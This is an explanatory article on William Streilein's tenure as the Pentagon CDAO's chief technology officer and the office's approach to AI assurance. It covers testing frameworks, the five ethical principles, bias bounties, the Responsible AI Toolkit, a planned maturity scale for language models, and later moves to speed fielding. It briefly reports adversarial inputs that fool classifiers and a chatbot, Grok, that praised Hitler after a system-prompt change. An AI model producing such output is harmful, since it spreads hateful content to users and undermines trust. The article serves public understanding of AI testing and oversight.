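# William Streilein on AI assurance, testing and red-teaming at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office

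## Who is William Streilein, and what was his job at the Pentagon?

William Streilein is a specialist in machine learning and cyber security. From 2022 to 2024 he was the first chief technology officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the US Department of Defense office that works to speed up the military's adoption of data and AI. He often spoke for the office in public, including about AI assurance, which means giving people affected by an AI system justified confidence that it meets its requirements and acts ethically. In those years the CDAO published guidance on responsible AI, developed ways of testing AI systems and paid members of the public to look for biased answers from chatbots, though Streilein's colleagues ran most of that work.

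### From Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon

Streilein has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Austin College, a master's in electronic and computer music from the University of Miami and a doctorate in cognitive and neural systems from Boston University, according to his official CDAO biography, *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*. He worked as a software engineer in the private sector for nine years before joining MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 1998.

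The laboratory is in Lexington, Massachusetts, and belongs to a university. Cate Burgan, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, describes it as a federally funded research and development center that dates from 1951 and has a charter to apply advanced technology to national security problems. The Defense Department funds it, so Streilein had been close to the military for more than two decades before he took a job at the Pentagon.

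For part of that time he led MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group, where he worked on applying AI and machine learning to cyber security problems such as threat detection, according to the laboratory's profile *William W. Streilein*. He also worked on computer vision and on passive network analysis, the study of a network's traffic without adding to it. He later moved to the Biotechnology and Human Systems Division, where he looked for uses of AI in biodefense, health and human performance.

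In early 2022 he left for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Defense Department's main body for AI. The JAIC (2022) announced on March 8 that he had taken over as its chief technology officer from Nand Mulchandani, who had come from Silicon Valley in 2019. Streilein has been described as a "first" chief technology officer, which is true only of the CDAO. The same announcement listed him as a chair of two academic workshops, one on AI for cyber security and the other on "Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems Assurance", so his interest in assurance predated his Pentagon job.

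### The office he joined

The JAIC was by then on its way out as a separate body. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had decided to gather the department's scattered data and AI work under one official. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* created the position of Chief Digital and AI Officer from February 1, 2022, with a direct line to Hicks, and set June 1 as the target for a fully working office. (That direct line lasted until 2025, when the department put the CDAO under its research and engineering chief.)

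The merger combined the JAIC, the office of the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and Advana (a data and analytics platform that had developed under the department's comptroller). FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office* reported that the new office met its June deadline and listed Streilein among the senior appointments as chief technology officer.

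Craig Martell led the CDAO from that summer until April 2024. Radha Plumb took over that month, according to the CDAO's *News / Media* page. Martell described the office to Congress shortly before he left, in *Statement for the Record*. Most headquarters staffs at the Pentagon write policy and oversee others, but Martell (2024) wrote that the CDAO's orders were "not only to lead and oversee, but to do and deliver". The office drafted the department's strategy for data and AI, and it also built and bought software. Its products ranged from dashboards that let senior officials follow the department's performance to Smart Sensor, a project that put object-detection software aboard an MQ-9 Reaper drone so that the aircraft would not have to transmit all of its video to the ground.

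That double role gave the office a stake in both speed and caution. Martell wrote of an "inherent tension" between being ready to "fight tonight" and wanting to "get it done right".

### Who did what

Several people in the CDAO had a hand in making AI trustworthy, and their titles are easy to confuse.

The Responsible AI Division managed the department's program for putting its ethical principles into practice. Diane Staheli, who had led a research group on AI assurance at Lincoln Laboratory, became its head in 2022 and still held that title in March 2023, according to USGIF's speaker biography, *Diane Staheli* (2023). By early 2024 the acting chief was Matthew Johnson, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) also identifies him as chief architect of the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of questions,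 worksheets and software tools that helps project teams apply the principles. The CDAO released the toolkit for voluntary use in November 2023.

Johnson's division also ran public contests to find bias in language models. When the first one opened in January 2024, Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the Responsible AI Division would oversee it, and the department's announcement, carried by HSToday, quoted Johnson as the division's acting chief. Streilein did not run these pilot contests and was not responsible for their design.

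A separate group handled assessment and assurance, which in practice meant testing. Jane Pinelis was the CDAO's first chief of AI assurance. David Jin also led the AI Assessment and Assurance division before he took charge of introducing GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI tools. According to the CDAO's *David Jin*, at the division he developed methods for testing and continuously monitoring AI, including the department's approach to evaluating large language models. Responsibilities have since shifted. A later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, describes Johnson as the department's lead for both responsible AI and AI assurance, so his present title doesn't reliably show who did what in Streilein's time.

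According to Defense Daily's *CDAO Chief Outlines Needs To Scale Generative AI Use Across DoD*, Hicks set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study how the department could use generative AI, and put the CDAO in charge of it. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo ran the task force. He had worked near Streilein before, as the office's lead for "AI/ML scaffolding", according to the contact list in one of Streilein's slide decks for an industry audience.

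Scaffolding was the part of the work most closely tied to Streilein as chief technology officer. It means the shared tools and services that a military unit needs before it can build or buy its own AI system. Streilein's slide deck *AI/ML Scaffolding and AI Assurance* lists data labeling, catalogs of existing models, software for monitoring model performance, testing tools, access to contracts and help with legal agreements over data. For example, a logistics command that wanted to predict spare-part shortages could use these services instead of creating its own. The deck ends by asking companies for white papers and demonstrations, including on assurance.

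His remaining role was to represent the office. When he left, the CDAO's leadership credited him with establishing the chief technology office and shaping the department's thinking on generative AI and scaffolding. Their statement to Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop, reported in *CDAO's first tech chief Bill Streilein exits for academia*, also called him "often the face of CDAO in numerous public fora". Farewell statements tend to be generous, but this description fits his post. Streilein advised, set technical direction and explained the office's thinking to industry, universities and other parts of government, while the divisions carried out the programs. When he described a testing method or a responsible-AI tool on stage, a colleague's team had usually done the work or was about to do it.

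### Departure and after

The CDAO announced on August 19, 2024 that Streilein would return to Lincoln Laboratory at the end of the summer. He may never have fully left the laboratory. His Pentagon biography said he had "been at Lincoln Laboratory since 1998", and Burgan noticed that his LinkedIn profile still listed it as a current employer on the day of the announcement. According to Burgan, his two and a half years at the Pentagon were his only direct work for the federal government.

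At Lincoln Laboratory he spent about a year advising on the adoption of AI, chiefly for biotechnology. Noblis, which supplies science and technology services to federal agencies, appointed him chief technology officer in October 2025 (Noblis, 2025). George Mason University's *Noblis CTO Bill Streilein Joins George Mason Honors College Advisory Board* (2026) reports that he still held that job when he joined the board in June 2026. In the Noblis announcement Streilein praised the company for placing "ethics and public benefit" at the center of its work, but this remark did not address how to test AI systems. He does not appear to have made a public statement on AI assurance since he left the Pentagon, so his stated views on it date from 2022 to 2024 and are based on the systems of those years.

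### The vocabulary of assurance

In his slides, Streilein described the goal of assurance at the CDAO as giving "stakeholders" justified confidence in the department's AI systems. The stakeholders were the troops who use a system, their commanders, program managers, acquisition staff, regulators, taxpayers and allied countries. In his formula, arguments plus evidence equal justified confidence. A good reputation or a lack of trouble so far would not be enough by itself. Martell also used "justified confidence" in his testimony, for the trust that users can have when measurable criteria show that a model works within the limits their mission requires.

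In the slides, assurance has two components, responsible AI and test and evaluation, which correspond roughly to the office's two groups. Test and evaluation is how the military measures whether a system works as required, both during development and in realistic use. The armed forces tested aircraft, radios and missiles this way long before they bought any AI. Smart Sensor is an example of a newer kind of product tested this way. In fiscal year 2023, its team carried out development flight tests and then a limited operational assessment during a deployment with the US command for the Indo-Pacific. Martell reported that the deployment had been very useful but that some of its objectives still needed work.

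Red-teaming is a more hostile form of examination, in which testers try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses before an enemy or an unlucky user does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the adversary. Professionals usually do this work, but the CDAO also wanted to involve the public. In a notice reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI bias bounty programs* (2023), the department said it was interested in "grassroots/crowdsourced red-teaming" and sought companies to run a bias bounty, a contest that pays people for finding biased outputs.

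The targets of those contests were large language models. Engineers train these models on vast amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next, and chatbots use this ability to answer questions, summarize documents and write. The same model can do any of these things for a doctor, a lawyer or an intelligence analyst. An object detector on a drone has a much narrower job, so it is easier to say what a correct output would be.

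### The five ethical principles

The CDAO did not start from a blank page when it decided what its systems should be tested for. In February 2020, two years before Streilein arrived, the Defense Department had adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months developing them in consultation with AI experts, current and former defense leaders and the public. The principles apply in combat and outside it. In the wording of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and each word carries a specific demand:

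- Responsible: the department's personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation that an auditor could follow.
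- Reliable: every system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system exists.
- Governable: a system must do its intended job, be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and allow people to disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

"Bias" here means more than prejudice against a group of people. The department's 2023 call for a bounty contractor defined it as "the systematic errors that an AI system generates due to incorrect assumptions", which would include an image classifier that consistently mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft. Equity has nonetheless become the most contested of the five principles. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in January 2026, "Gone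 are the days of equitable AI".

The 2020 memorandum made the JAIC responsible for coordinating the principles, so the organization Streilein joined already had the job of putting them into practice. Hicks reaffirmed them in May 2021, and in June 2022 the department published a plan for carrying them out, with more than 60 lines of work. Streilein included all five principles in his slides, right after his outline of the office's testing process.

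The "reliable" principle mattered most for Streilein's work because it required testing. The official text makes the safety, security and effectiveness of AI "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". A single acceptance test before purchase would not satisfy that requirement, and a good result in one setting would not automatically carry over to another. During its Pacific deployment, the Smart Sensor team had to retrain a system for work at sea that was first set up for missions over land. Earlier trials could not show how well it would find ships, even if they had shown that it could pick out vehicles on a road. On a plain reading of the principle, the department had to test the system again. The principle does not specify how much testing is enough, or what should happen when a commander wants a tool before testing is finished.

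## Why did he tie the adoption of AI to assurance?

The CDAO existed to get AI into use, and Streilein, its chief technology officer, argued that testing served that aim. Soldiers and commanders do not use tools they distrust, he argued, so giving them good reason for trust would speed adoption. Testing was nonetheless an awkward subject for him, since a test can delay a system or show that nobody should use it.

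### From distrust to adoption

At a summit for government contractors in October 2022, Streilein counted distrust of AI and public resistance to it among the biggest obstacles to its adoption in the Defense Department, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CDAO CTO William Streilein*. "It's a capability, it's a technology. It's not SkyNet," he told the audience, referring to the AI villain of the *Terminator* films. He proposed training, along with toolkits that would show people that automated systems are useful rather than threatening.

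Others had already warned that distrust would keep AI from being used. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress and the public would withdraw their support.

The commission was describing people who distrust AI because it has failed them, whereas Streilein's joke was about people who distrust it because of a film. Training can correct a mistaken idea of what an image classifier does, but it should not reassure a pilot whose classifier missed three ships this week. That pilot needs evidence that somebody has fixed the problem.

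Streilein had something to offer both groups. In June 2024 he praised new courses for senior leaders at MIT, Johns Hopkins and the Naval Postgraduate School. *DOD, partners find data sharing challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reported that the courses were helping to "dispel the mystery" around AI. On evidence, his slides cite a goal called "Warfighter Trust" from the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The goal combines education with a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.

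By the end of 2023 the argument had become the department's public position on generative AI. The Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023) opens with a senior official, evidently Streilein, saying that trust and responsibility guide its adoption. He also reported that Task Force Lima had identified nearly 200 possible uses for the technology. According to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO Continuing to Accelerate Adoption of GenAI*, the task force collected these within a couple of months by asking units across the department for ideas. Demand on that scale suggests that many units already wanted the tools and that distrust was not holding everyone back. The harder problem was deciding which tools to trust for which jobs.

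The argument has a gap, because evidence speeds the adoption of a system that works but should slow or stop the adoption of one that doesn't. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, covered both cases when she described AI as useful only where it is "both trusted and trustworthy", in a speech that the Department of Defense reported. Training alone could lead people to trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

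Lack of trust was only one of several obstacles to adoption. At the 2022 summit Streilein also named locked-up data, restrictive policies, slow purchasing and teams building separately. He said he could probably build a language translator overnight, but wondered whether it would work with what other people were building. Neither his slides nor those of Matthew Johnson, the responsible-AI chief, contain any data on how much adoption depends on trust. Johnson nevertheless stated the link as fact in *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025), where he wrote that ensuring warfighter trust "catalyzes adoption", under the motto "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

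### Assurance as a shared service

In his industry-day slides, *AI/ML Scaffolding and AI Assurance*, Streilein turned the argument into a plan. A chart shows five levels of AI adoption, from "nascent" to "integral", across the department's activities, from office administration to combat. The aim was to raise adoption across the whole department, and scaffolding, a set of shared services, was meant to remove the obstacles.

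The slides list assurance as one of these services, next to data labeling and legal advice. It includes software for running tests ("harnesses"), test methods and help with partitioning data, which means keeping test examples separate from training examples. A small unit with a good idea may have nobody who knows how to do this. If the CDAO supplies the tools, the unit can concentrate on its mission.

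The slides also show when assurance takes place in a system's life cycle. A military unit supplies data from its mission, and companies and laboratories compete to build models with a cleaned-up version of it. Testers then try the models on separate data and apply the responsible-AI tools. The models that pass go to the unit, and its experience is used in the next round.

Streilein's scheme combined test and evaluation with responsible AI because each covers what the other can miss. Testers may establish that a system finds ships reliably without checking whether the data's source is documented or what harm a mistake would do. Responsible-AI tools such as "data cards" and harm analyses address those questions, but a well-documented system can still perform badly. Streilein treated responsibility as essential. In 2022 he joked about adding the word "responsible" to the office's name, "because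 we don't do any other kind of AI, right?"

The formula "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence" was in common use in the office. Jane Pinelis, then its assurance chief, said her directorate aimed to provide "the arguments and evidence" that systems meet troops' needs, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022). She added that no system would ever be perfect.

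### An invented example

Suppose a navy unit wants software to pick out patrol boats in drone images of a busy strait. The example and its numbers are invented. The developer claims that in daylight and calm weather, in this strait, the classifier will find at least 95 percent of the patrol boats in its images.

The evidence is a test on 1,000 new images, each showing one patrol boat. The classifier finds 970 of the boats, or 97 percent, and ordinary sampling error puts the true rate between about 96 and 98 percent. If the testers had used only 100 images and the classifier had found 97 boats, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 92 percent, so the same score would not support the claim.

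To connect the test result to the claim, the developer has to argue that the 1,000 images resemble what the drone will see, that none of them was in the training data, and that 95 percent is good enough for the job. The developer might support the last point by noting that an analyst also watches the strait by radar, so a boat that the software misses will not go entirely unnoticed.

Several findings or changes would defeat the claim without altering the test score. The images might all come from one week and show the same dozen boats over and over, which would make the sample much smaller than it looks. Most of the 30 misses might involve one small, fast type of boat that is also the most dangerous. An adversary might repaint its boats. If the unit starts flying at night, the claim doesn't apply, and if the developer retrains the model, the old evidence describes a different classifier.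 The developer also needs a second claim about false alarms, because a system that labels every fishing boat a patrol boat would satisfy the first.

### A fuller version in 2025

Streilein's short formula doesn't specify who has to accept the argument or how long the confidence lasts. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) supplied much of this missing detail in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They came from the CDAO, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. David Jin was in the CDAO's testing division.

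In their framework, the top-level claim about every system is that, within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. More specific claims, such as the one about patrol boats, support this claim. An "assurance case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. The system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted its assurance case.

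The work has three phases. To prepare, developers describe the mission and the system (including foreseeable misuse), write the claims, and decide what evidence they need and who will review it. They then establish assurance by repeatedly testing and repairing the system until the reviewers accept the case. Once the system is in service, they maintain assurance by monitoring it, controlling changes, and reassessing it at regular intervals or when something important changes. In the invented example, a developer who retrained the classifier would have to revisit the evidence.

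Kapusta and colleagues also wanted assurance to speed up adoption. Streilein mostly talked about users who hesitate, while Kapusta's group was more concerned with developers who don't know what the department requires and have to satisfy safety, cybersecurity, legal and performance reviewers one after another. Each reviewing office may want its own report or a repeat of the same test. A single assurance case would let a team reuse its evidence.

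It might also catch problems that separate offices miss. In one of their illustrations, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but nobody asks whether a deliberately misleading pattern in front of its camera could make the robot move dangerously.

This explanation of how assurance could speed adoption is more convincing than the one based on trust, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about AI. But the framework is still a proposal. Kapusta and colleagues reported no trial of it and acknowledged that it needed more detail before programs could use it. They also left each program to make the hardest decision, which is how much performance to require and how much risk to accept.

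### Can testing justify confidence in AI?

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI doubt that evidence of this sort can justify much confidence when failure would be very serious. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), written in support of a Pentagon research program, they argued that testing alone is enough only for "everyday risks". Engineers of critical systems aim for less than one failure in a billion uses, and reach that level by understanding almost completely how a system works. Nobody understands a trained neural network that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that its inner workings "do not support the understanding required for justified confidence".

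Without that understanding, testers would need a very large number of trials. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million trials in a row without a failure. For once in a billion, they need about three billion. The trials must also resemble real use, and the count starts again whenever the developer changes the model. A thousand pictures of boats can support a claim of 95 percent accuracy, but they are far too few to establish failure rates this low.

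Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the AI itself as little as possible. They prefer to surround it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can assure by conventional means, and to add further layers of defense in case a guard fails. In the strait, a conventional radar could measure each vessel and reject the label "patrol boat" for anything as long as a tanker. But many guards need AI to perceive the world, as a self-driving car does to recognize other vehicles. Any guard also needs a clear definition of unacceptable behavior, which is easier to write for a robot arm than for a chatbot.

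Streilein never proposed to rely on testing alone. His formula includes arguments, and his slides call for monitoring after a system enters service. Kapusta and colleagues accepted the premise of the objection, writing that testers cannot test every condition a modern model may meet. A developer could use their framework to argue that a system with safeguards is safe even though the AI inside it is not fully reliable. Some of the uses Streilein's office had in mind were also modest. Leidos' *National Security AI Leaders Discuss Guiding Principles, Commitment to Ethical AI* (2024), a contractor's summary of a discussion in which he took part, describes language models as useful at that time for back-office tasks and updates to old code.

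For work like that, good tests and a person who checks the output may be enough. That defense is weaker for weapons and other uses where one failure could kill someone. In his slides, Streilein presents the same formula for all of the department's AI and doesn't say where testing stops being enough.

### Does assurance slow things down?

The other objection became official policy after he had left. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, whose title uses the Defense Department's new secondary name. In it he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department wants to eliminate "blockers" (Department of War, 2026). A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any non-statutory requirement.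 The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, and must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

Hegseth repeated the message that month in a speech at SpaceX's site in Texas. According to Air University, he said that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and that "we are blowing up these barriers". He probably meant that testing was itself a barrier, rather than that something was keeping testers from their work, because the memorandum's list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He did not call for an end to testing, but he treated it as a source of delay.

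There is a serious case for Hegseth's position. Troops who wait two years for a well-tested tool face danger without it, and an adversary may not wait. As Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade makes sense if the untested tool mostly works, but without a test, a commander has little basis for knowing whether it does, and the risk may move from the purchasing office to the troops.

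Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized the direction of policy in 2025, when the CDAO awarded contracts for four companies' advanced models. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the awards took to come together. She saw signs of a push for faster adoption "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". She accepted that research projects and experiments might not need such checks, but the CDAO had said these contracts would help with critical national security problems. She thought the published results for the four models would probably not meet the usual standard for critical military uses.

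Khlaaf also pointed to cuts at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Hegseth had ordered its authorized civilian staff cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but identified no case of this happening.

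The CDAO lost standing in the same period. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ended its direct reporting line to his office, saying he wanted to connect research more closely with use and deliver AI faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority, while supporters expected it to strengthen the link between laboratory and battlefield.

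In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described responsible AI in Streilein's terms, as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorized responsible-AI positions by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization. The working council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

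The auditors also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI goals, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said it could not get the responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers kept details of their models secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The GAO cautioned against treating the 10 projects as representative of the whole department.

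These findings count against a strong version of Streilein's argument. The department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, so a shortage of assurance staff evidently did not stop units from adopting AI. Leaders can also increase adoption by ordering it, measuring it and giving three million people access to a chatbot, as the January strategy set out to do. The findings don't rule out a weaker version of the argument, that people may open a tool because it is available but still decline to rely on it when the stakes are high. Neither project counts nor the usage figures that Hegseth asked the CDAO to collect can show whether that is true.

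### Advice or a binding condition?

Streilein spoke as though adoption depended on assurance, but his scheme gave the CDAO no power to stop a unit from using an untested system. In his slides, the office would "provide, broker, and advise". The Responsible AI Toolkit was voluntary. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues includes formal approval points, but programs choose whether to follow it, and each sets its own standard for passing.

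The five ethical principles had more force as official policy, but they did not specify how much testing to do. The CDAO wrote the guidance, and the armed services and agencies were responsible for carrying it out, so they needed clear rules from the CDAO. In 2025 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the CDAO was overdue in issuing both its AI policy and a plan for its adoption strategy. The delay had left others in the department unsure what the CDAO was responsible for.

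The January 2026 memorandum does not mention or repeal the five principles. It instructs the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum's directives, which redefine responsible AI around "objectivity" and freedom from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires by law for certain weapons, but it can waive the department's own rules, including any testing requirement for a chatbot or an image classifier that rests on those rules alone.

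## How would the military test an AI system and judge a language model?

In spring 2024 the CDAO published general guidance on testing AI systems. Matthew Johnson's staff had already released the Responsible AI Toolkit. Both approaches were harder to apply to language models, since one model can do many jobs and a question may have several good answers. The office began work on a separate scale for them, the "maturity model", which Streilein previewed in March 2024.

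### Model, system, user and mission

The CDAO (2024) divided testing into four parts. In a model test of the invented classifier that finds patrol boats in drone images, testers score it on images it has never seen and examine the data behind it. In a systems-integration test, they run it on the drone's own computer, where it has to work with the camera and the radio link and withstand tampering. For "human systems integration", they watch analysts use it, to learn whether the analysts trust it too much or too little and whether it adds to their workload. In an operational test, a crew flies realistic missions against a realistic adversary.

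A good result in one part is little evidence of good results in the others. The classifier might find 97 percent of the boats on a laboratory machine but take a minute per image on the drone. It might also raise so many false alarms that tired analysts start dismissing all of them, and nobody could learn that from the model's score alone.

The office's testers had learned some of this from difficult experience. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) warns colleagues that they will almost certainly split their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, and should save some for later. It says to expect the first choice of metrics to be wrong too. It also says that generative AI makes it even more important to evaluate the person and the machine as a unit. The paper lists "how much test is enough?" as a question that AI makes harder, but does not answer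 it.

Their software covered less than their guidance. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of free-standing testing tools, dealt only with the model itself and started with image classification and object detection. One tool simulates realistic damage to an image, another attacks the classifier with deceptive inputs, and a third checks the data for mistakes in human-made labels. The team started there partly because such tools can be reused across missions, which is harder to do with a test of how analysts behave under pressure.

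The testers also wanted to start testing earlier than usual and continue after a system enters service. Aircraft and radios need checks in service too, but an AI system can get worse at its job while every part of it still works. This can happen, for example, when the fishing fleet changes its boats and the classifier's training images no longer resemble what is on the water.

A language model's behavior can change even without retraining, so a test from a week earlier may be of little use. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf gave the example of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which praised Adolf Hitler after an update to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation.

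Other Pentagon offices have since added their own documents. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, covers tests during development. The CDAO still offered its four framework documents in July 2026.

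### From an ethical principle to a test

The test guidance covers how to measure a system. The Responsible AI Toolkit is meant to help a team work out what could go wrong, and so what to measure. It starts with the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. The team rates each risk by its likelihood and consequences. If several AI systems feed one another, the team also considers how much each depends on the rest.

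The risk guide leads into an assessment called SHIELD, which has six groups of activities that a team works through in order. As Johnson and Hanna explain, the team records each problem in a "statement of concern" and tracks it for the life of the system. The assessment links to a database of more than 70 tools. People can filter the questions by role, so a program manager doesn't have to read those meant for a data scientist. A "gate" setting shows only the most essential questions for moving to the next stage.

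Suppose the patrol-boat team is considering the "equitable" principle, which concerns bias. The following details are invented. The team notices that most of the fishing boats in its training data are steel trawlers, although wooden dhows also use the strait. It writes a statement of concern that the software may mistake dhows for patrol boats and endanger the dhows' crews. The team chooses the false-alarm rate for each kind of fishing boat as its metric and decides that neither rate may exceed 4 percent.

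The team then tests the classifier on 500 new images of trawlers and 500 of dhows. The classifier wrongly flags 10 trawlers, or 2 percent, and 45 dhows, or 9 percent, so it fails. The team measured the two rates separately because of the statement of concern. If it had measured only the average in normal traffic, with nine trawlers for every dhow, the false-alarm rate would have been 2.7 percent and the classifier would have passed. The team can now collect more pictures of dhows, retrain the classifier, test it on fresh images and update the record.

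The toolkit does not supply the 4 percent limit. The team has to choose it, and a team under pressure could choose 10 percent.

CDAO's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition* requires teams to consider some of the most useful questions before a purchase, including whether the supplier will let them audit the model, who is accountable if it fails, and whether the budget covers monitoring, retraining and eventual retirement. Other questions are whether the team has measured justified confidence among users, whether it is at an acceptable level, and "Can it be increased?" These reflect the office's concern with hesitant users. A team assessing a chatbot should be just as ready to ask whether users' confidence should be lower.

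The office launched a version of its toolkit for generative AI on December 11, 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it shares much of its content with the original but adds 33 tools, new or revised questions, and a guide that helps people decide whether generative AI suits their problem. The guide is valuable because a simpler tool, such as a spreadsheet, can sometimes do the job without a chatbot's mistakes. Johnson and Hanna had listed toolkit versions for classified networks as future work in February 2024, and the Marine Corps told GAO that it still lacked them.

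### A scale for language models

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes the task force's job as developing, evaluating, recommending and monitoring generative AI. By March 2024, the task force had listed more than 200 possible uses. It eventually studied hundreds of workflows and sorted them into 15 areas, CDAO chief Radha Plumb told reporters at a briefing covered by DefenseScoop. The areas included warfighting functions, such as command and control, and administrative ones, such as finance and health records.

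A wrong answer does far more harm in some of these areas than in others, so a single verdict on a model would be nearly useless. *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024) opened a February working session on how to match models to uses. Under the approach in the session's slides, a unit first identifies the abilities a task requires of the model, such as summarizing or retrieving facts. It then decides how much the task's success depends on each ability, and finally assesses the model against those needs.

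Streilein described the planned product at a conference the next month. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024), he said version 1.0 would contain "a simple rubric of five levels" for how far a model ensures accuracy and completeness on its own, datasets for comparing models, and a process for bringing a model of a given level into a unit's work. A low level would not rule a model out. According to GovConWire's *CDAO’s William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* (2024), Streilein said people could use the rating to see what their workflow needed before they could accept the output, such as a person to verify it.

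Streilein's main worry was that people would trust language models too easily. He called them amazing but also dangerous, because they give AI a "very human-like interface" and not everyone understands that an algorithm is predicting words. A chatbot's fluency is no guide to whether its answers are right. According to the working-session slides, small changes in a prompt can also produce large changes in the answer, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a slightly different one well.

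A prompt can give sensitive information to a system that should not have it, even if the model's answer is accurate. Besides testing a model's accuracy, a unit therefore has to decide which data it may give to the model.

### The self-driving car and its limits

Streilein and Martell, his chief, borrowed the idea from the scale for self-driving cars. That scale runs from zero, where a person does everything, to five, where the car needs no human help in any circumstances. Streilein pointed to the middle of the scale, where a car may keep to its lane and avoid obstacles while the driver remains responsible for leaving the highway at the right exit. He wanted users of language models to understand that they too still had work to do.

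Martell used the scale to counter exaggerated marketing. He told Congress in March 2024 that some people claimed generative AI was at level five when it was really at level three, with "a couple folks" doing some level-four work. He was rating the models of that time, and today's models are far more capable.

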